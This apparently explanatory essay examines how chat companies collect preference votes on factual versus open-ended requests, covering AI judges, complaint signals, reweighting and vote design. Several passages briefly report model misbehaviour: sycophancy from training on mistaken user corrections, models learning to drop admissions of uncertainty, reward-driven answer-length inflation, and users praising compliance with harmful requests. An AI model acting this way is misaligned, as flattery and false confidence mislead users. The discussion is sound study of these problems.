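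In one of the study's attempts to help raters, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each. On FACTS, they were 26 points less accurate than people who worked without suggestions. Sonnet couldn't search the web in this condition, so many of its suggestions may have been wrong, and the researchers didn't assign people to conditions at random. Even so, the gap suggests that a company that wants someone to check a fact should ask them to find the answer first, instead of showing them two candidates as a preference comparison does.

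These findings don't describe everyday questions. The researchers chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, because combining two judges helps little if one is nearly always right. A current model presumably knows when the Titanic sank, so a company could send that question to the AI without a sophisticated router.

One of the datasets was closer to a test of taste, since judges had to predict which of two chatbot replies a particular user had preferred. On the test questions, committees agreed with the user 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, where chance would give 50%. The judges saw less of the conversation than the user had, which must have made the task harder. But the result suggests that the user is hard to replace on open-ended requests, even if others can judge the factual ones.

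### Experts

Experts make the most sense for questions that matter a great deal and that neither a program nor a quick search can settle, such as whether a medical trial was sound. There is little direct evidence on how much better they would be than chat users at choosing between two answers. It is better to have them label the correct answer, as in the trial-assessment task that Pronesti and colleagues used. Much of that task's data comes from Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, and each label records whether a trial's risk of bias is low, high or unclear. A program can use the label to mark every answer the model writes to that question, whereas a vote applies only to the two answers the expert saw.

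This lets an expert cover more in the same time, but it works only if the answer stays the same and is short enough to compare automatically. Consistency checks could help the company choose which questions to send.

### Corrections during the conversation

Users who can't judge a factual answer when they first see it can sometimes judge it later. Someone who runs a program may find that it crashes, and a parent who checks the school's website may find a different date. If they then complain in the chat, the company learns about an error that a vote between two answers wouldn't have revealed.

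Shi, Wang and colleagues looked for such signals in 148,715 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 sorted users' messages into nine kinds of satisfaction, such as thanks and praise, and nine kinds of dissatisfaction, including factual errors, requests for revision, and complaints about style or missing detail. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one signal, and dissatisfied messages outnumbered satisfied ones by more than three to one. The researchers built training pairs in which the losing answer was the one that had prompted a complaint. GPT-4 wrote the winning answer after summarising what the user wanted.

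That works for a user who wants a shorter email, because the user has said what to change. It is riskier for facts. If a user says only that a date is wrong, GPT-4 may replace it with another wrong date, and the method does not check the new one. Signals of satisfaction and dissatisfaction are also hard to interpret. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with human experts was 0.69 on satisfaction and 0.50 on dissatisfaction. But the experts' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.70 and 0.54.

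In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that over half contained feedback, mostly negative. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users had praised the chatbot for complying with a harmful request.

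They then tested whether the content of complaints could improve training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, working either with the complaint included or from the original request alone. The researchers trained two small models on each set of rewrites. Including the complaint improved results in three of four cases on a test of short questions. On a test of longer, more detailed requests, it worsened results in all four cases, in one of them lowering the score from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow clear instructions.

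*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a rewritten answer. The model goes back over its own answer and calculates how likely each word would have been if it had already seen the user's next message. For each word, the training signal is

ln(probability with the message / probability without it)

Suppose the model wrote that term ends on 25 June, and the user replied that the school's website says the 18th. If the probability of "25" falls from 60% to 5%, the signal is ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes that word less likely. Words that the correction doesn't affect, such as "term ends", get a signal near zero, whereas a preference vote affects the whole answer. But if the user is mistaken and the model goes along with them, training will teach it the user's mistake, which is another way it can become sycophantic.

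For factual requests, it is therefore safer to treat a complaint as a reason to check the answer than as a training label. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 dates, of which 1,000 are wrong, and users report 10% of the wrong dates and 0.5% of the right ones. The company gets 100 justified reports and 45 mistaken ones, so a reported date has a 69% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for dates in general. It can then check 145 answers against a source instead of 10,000. This could also catch the consistent errors that a consistency check would miss. The company would learn very little from silence, though, because a date that nobody reported would still have a 9% chance of being wrong.

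## What is lost by not asking about factual requests?

A company that never asks users which answer they prefer on factual requests has to guess what they want beyond a correct answer. It can check a date on a school's website, for example, but that won't show whether the parent who asked wanted the date alone or a paragraph about the holidays around it. The company may also misjudge how two models compare, overlook questions it has wrongly treated as settled, and miss corrections from users who know the subject. Some of these losses are serious, but a company can avoid most of them without asking about every request.

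### Two correct answers can still differ

Users may well prefer one correct answer to a factual question over another. In reply to "When did the Titanic sink?", one answer might give only the date, 15 April 1912, while another might add the iceberg, the ship's speed and the number of people who died. Lambert argues in *Beyond “Just Style”* that style is a core part of what preference training provides, because the way an answer presents information is closely tied to the information itself.

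Votes on other requests, such as toasts, may not teach a model how to present facts such as dates, because people seem to want different styles for different types of request. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report evidence for this in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They sorted about 5,200 pairs of answers from Arena by type of request and had GPT-4 Turbo rate the answers on 29 properties, such as novelty and politeness. For each type, they then used a regression to estimate how likely an answer was to win if it did better than its rival on one property and equally well on the rest.

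| Type of request | Properties voters favoured most | Properties voters favoured least |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | No severe errors, length, relevance | Interactivity, admitting limits, harmlessness |
| Exam questions | No severe errors, step-by-step reasoning, authoritative tone | No minor errors, politeness, no moderate errors |
| Advice | Rich information, length, good formatting | Harmlessness, admitting limits, no minor errors |
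| Creative writing | Novelty, no severe errors, meeting the user's constraints | Harmlessness, interactivity, admitting limits |

Novelty ranks first for creative writing, but the top three for knowledge questions include length and not novelty. Voters may dislike a property in the last column or just be indifferent to it. Averaged over all types of request, an answer with fewer minor errors had a 49% chance of winning, compared with 63% for one with fewer severe errors. The study counted only pairs in which the voter picked a winner.

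### Do preferences about style carry over?

In newer studies, only some preferences carry over from one type of request to another. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. Answers with more bold text tended to win on most tasks. Those with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning for explanations and 15% higher odds for writing. Emoji use was associated with about 12% higher odds for writing but made almost no difference for explanations, while code blocks helped in coding and hurt slightly in writing. These figures are only suggestive, because they sorted requests by keyword, left about a third unsorted, and had no category for short factual questions.

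In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to separate tastes that depend on the request from tastes that depend on the person. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time on an average request and 66% of the time on some kinds of request. The taste for tables depended much more on the person. Tables helped slightly on average, but they estimate from their model that 42% of users would rather not have one.

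If a taste belongs to the person, a company could learn it from requests for toasts and apply it to questions about dates. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found some support for this among 1,396 people who had each rated several models' answers to their own requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But with a median of six conversations per person, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. Applying such tastes to factual requests also carries a risk. In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), models that had a user's history matched that user's preferences better on new tasks but still risked making up evidence.

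Reward models trained on preferences from one source can also predict preferences from another. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that models trained on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, predicted preferences well elsewhere. This is encouraging, but a company whose gate excludes factual requests would need transfer in the opposite direction, from votes on toasts and advice to preferences about factual answers.

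A preference learned from one kind of request can become exaggerated in answers to another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained a reward model on English comparisons that favoured longer answers, then used it to train a language model. That model's answers grew well beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data. If a company learned about length only from essays and advice, its model's answers about dates could grow in the same way, with no votes on those answers to correct it.

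As in the example of the moon's phases, a company can check the facts first and then ask users to vote between two correct replies, ideally ones that differ in a single respect such as length. Holding the facts constant matters because Chen and colleagues found that people rated longer answers as more factual. If 56% of people prefer the short reply, Lee's rule of thumb implies that about 731 decisive votes would be enough to detect that preference, so the company could run a small study occasionally. It could also use those votes to test a reward model trained only on open-ended requests. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) proposes this kind of test, in which a reward model predicts preferences in a domain absent from its training data.

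How confident an answer sounds should depend on how often such answers are right, which the company can measure without a vote. Admitting limits was among the three least favoured properties in nine of the eleven groups of requests that Li and colleagues sorted by type or safety. This is partly reasonable, since a reply in which the model only says it can't help is not much use. But a model trained on such votes could also learn not to say "I'm not sure, so check the school's website".

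### Votes from only part of the traffic

A gate can also mislead a company about which of its models is better. Suppose that 60% of requests have a single answer, and that users prefer the new model's reply to the old one's on 45% of them. The other 40% are open-ended, and there the new model wins 60% of the time. (All these figures are invented, and the example ignores draws.) Across all requests, the new model's win rate is

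0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 60% = 51%

If the gate allows votes only on open-ended requests, the company sees 60% and concludes that the new model is much better. Collecting more votes won't correct this, because they will also come only from open-ended requests.

To fix this, the company also asks about a few randomly chosen single-answer requests. It records each request's selection probability, the chance that the request is chosen for a comparison, and weights each vote by 1 divided by that probability. A single-answer request with a 2% chance therefore stands for 50 requests, and an open-ended one with a 20% chance stands for 5.

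| | Single-answer | Open-ended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Selection probability | 2% | 20% | |
| Comparisons | 120 | 800 | 920 |
| Votes for the new model | 54 | 480 | 534 |
| Weight of each vote | 50 | 5 | |
| Weighted votes for the new model | 2,700 | 2,400 | 5,100 |
| All weighted votes | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Without weights, the new model appears to win 534 of 920 votes, or 58%. With weights, it wins 5,100 of 10,000, or 51%. Weighted results will vary between samples, but they will centre on the right figure. Weighting can't correct for a full gate, which gives single-answer requests a selection probability of zero and so leaves no votes on them to weight.

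The price is a noisier estimate. If one person changes their vote on a single-answer request, the result moves by half a percentage point, ten times as much as for an open-ended request. The variance of the estimate is

0.6² × (0.45 × 0.55)/120 + 0.4² × (0.6 × 0.4)/800 ≈ 0.00079

The 120 single-answer votes account for about 94% of this variance. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 920 votes drawn at random from all requests, so the weighted votes are only as precise as about 316 random ones. The 95% margin of error is about ±5.5 points, so the company couldn't tell whether the new model was better. Doubling the first selection probability to 4% would add 120 comparisons and reduce the standard error to about 2.0 points.

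Lee found that sampling in proportion to traffic is hard to improve on for evaluation, so it makes sense to compare models on a random sample of requests and use a gate only when collecting training data.

Fradkin and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to check how an AI model had scored answers for accuracy. A second model rescored the answers from 1,400 comparisons. The researchers had deliberately drawn 600 of these from cases with middling scores, where errors seemed most likely, so they weighted each comparison by how many it represented in the full collection. They could then examine the hard cases closely and still estimate that the two models' scores broadly agreed for 81% of all answers.

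Unlike AI judges, users don't answer every question put to them. The weights correct for which requests the company chose, but not for which users chose to vote. Suppose that, on single-answer requests, 60% of users who prefer the new model vote but only 40% of those who prefer the old one do. The new model's apparent win rate on those requests rises from 45% to 55%, and the weighted total rises from 51% to 57%. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that self-selection, the mix of requests and the kinds of people who visit all affect their own leaderboard. A chat product could at least record how often people skip a comparison, and on which requests.

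Even an exact win rate of 51% wouldn't show which model is more accurate. A company that cares about accuracy should also check the accuracy of a sample of the single-answer replies and report the result beside the win rate.

### Factual questions that people disagree about

A classifier would probably label "What is the sea between Japan and Korea called?" as factual. Many English maps use "Sea of Japan", but South Korea calls it the East Sea and objects to the other name. If the company never asks users which answer they prefer for questions like this, it may not notice that its answer favors one side of a dispute.

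Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studied two collections in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers, with at least one feeling strongly, for 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length contributed to about 40% of cases and unclear requests to about 20%. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

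Annotators disagreed about answers to several requests that look factual. They differed on how to present the differences between Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots, and on how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be. Another request read "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals". One reply said it was impossible to evaluate, and the other suggested an interpretation. A gate that skips factual requests could easily treat this as arithmetic with one answer, 20, and the company would never learn that people disagree about how to handle a garbled request.

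An ordinary reward model is little help in detecting such disputes. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a divisive pair as more divisive than one that annotators agreed on, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models trained to predict a range of opinions did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, but still made many errors. An AI judge picked a winner about as often in divisive MultiPref pairs (74%) as in agreed ones (73%). If the gate sends a contested question to an AI judge, the dispute may therefore go unnoticed.

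Votes wouldn't settle the name of the sea either, because averaging them would favour whichever side had more users. But if the vote split, especially by country or language, the company would know to review the question and perhaps give both names.

A classifier can be accurate overall and still exclude most of one group's votes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of open-ended requests come from one group of users and 10% from another, who write in a language the classifier handles badly. It mislabels 5% of the first group's requests as factual and 60% of the second's. It is still right about 89.5% of these requests, but the second group's share of the votes falls from 10% to 4.5%. Some groups have a low share even without a gate. Termignon and colleagues note that French made up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chats, which is one reason for building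 a French arena.

The 2% sample also helps here. The second group would send 1,000 of 10,000 open-ended requests, and the classifier would mislabel 600 of them. At the earlier selection probabilities, the company would get 12 votes on the mislabelled requests and 80 on the other 400. With weights of 50 and 5, those votes would again represent 1,000 requests. Twelve votes are far too few to learn the group's tastes from, but someone who reads those requests would quickly see that the classifier was wrong.

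### Users who know the answer

Some users would notice an error in one of the answers. A teacher who asks when term ends may know that one of the two dates falls on a Sunday, and a nurse may recognise an impossible dose. If the company doesn't ask these users, it loses knowledge that it would have to pay to get elsewhere.

Fradkin and colleagues come closest to estimating how many such voters there are. An AI model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands. When two answers fell in different bands and the voter didn't reject both, the higher-scoring answer won 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The researchers also tried dividing voters into three groups. In the version that best fitted the votes, 17% of voters gave accuracy more than five times the average weight, 48% gave it about a fifth of the average,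 and 35% gave it almost none.

Combining these weights with the study's main estimate of how much a less accurate answer puts off an average voter gives a rough prediction for each group. The first group would choose an answer that scored 7 over one that scored 3 more than 99% of the time, the second would do so about 55% of the time, and the third would be guessing. So a sixth of voters may supply nearly all the information about accuracy. Most of the votes can't be linked to a particular person, so these voters may not be a fixed set of experts. The same user could be in the first group when asking about nursing and in the third when asking about ships.

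Asking "Which response do you prefer?" mixes these informed votes with everyone else's. Suppose 1,000 users see two answers, one with the right date and one with the wrong date. Of these users, 170 know the answer and choose correctly, while 60% of the other 830 choose the wrong date because that answer sounds more confident. The right date gets 502 votes and the wrong one 498, so the company can't tell from the votes which date is right.

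Now suppose the company asks "Is either answer wrong?" and allows "not sure" as a response. The 170 again identify the wrong date. If 80% of the others say they aren't sure and the rest guess as before, 236 people flag the wrong date and 100 flag the correct one. About 70% of the flags are right, which is enough for the company to decide what to check first. These numbers are invented. The advantage depends on people admitting that they don't know. If only 20% of the others did so, about 52% of the flags would be right.

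### Gentler designs than a full gate

Changing the question is one of several ways to get better votes without refusing to ask.

| Design | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Draw and "both wrong" buttons | People with no preference needn't invent one | Users who can't judge may still pick a winner |
| Skip button | Fewer random votes from people in a hurry | Those who vote may differ from those who skip |
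| Opt-out | Users who dislike comparisons stop seeing them | Their tastes disappear from the data |
| "Is either answer wrong?" | Knowledgeable users can report an error | Some users will accuse the right answer |
| Full gate | No mistaken votes on requests it identifies as factual | No votes on style, and no warning when the gate is wrong |

The evidence is strongest for adding extra buttons, since about a third of Arena's votes are draws. On a factual question, a "both wrong" button would be more useful than Arena's "both are bad", which can also mean that the answers are too long or too vague.

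People also seem willing to say that a question doesn't apply to them. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, people had to rate how much various reasons mattered to their choice. In conversations on a topic they chose themselves, 21% marked "not applicable" when asked whether the answer reflected their values. People would probably use a skip button often too.

An opt-out is harder to correct for. If people who like short answers are the most annoyed by having to read two, they will opt out first, and the remaining votes will make long answers seem more popular than they are. The company could compare the earlier votes of people who opted out with everyone else's, but it would have no votes from people who opted out at the first request.

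Another option is to let people judge each answer separately. HelpSteer2's annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5, so two good answers could both get a 5 and two wrong ones could both get a 1. compar:IA lets users react to a single message as well as vote on the whole conversation, so a user who spots a wrong date can report it without endorsing the other answer.

The timing of a vote may matter as well. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after several. This doesn't show that waiting makes people more careful, because those who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't. Randomly varying when the question appears would be an easy way to test whether waiting has an effect.

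A company could also collect every vote and remove the influence of style statistically. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking. But the adjusted ranking didn't agree better with independent tests of ability. Its correlation with one broad index was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw votes. Better models may also format their answers better, and if so, adjusting for style removes some of the difference in quality too.

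All these designs except the opt-out still show two answers to someone who wanted one, so they save users little time. For factual requests, it seems better to combine the accuracy question with a small random sample. At 2%, the company would interrupt 120 of the 6,000 people in the earlier example, instead of the 1,200 if it asked about facts as often as about toasts.
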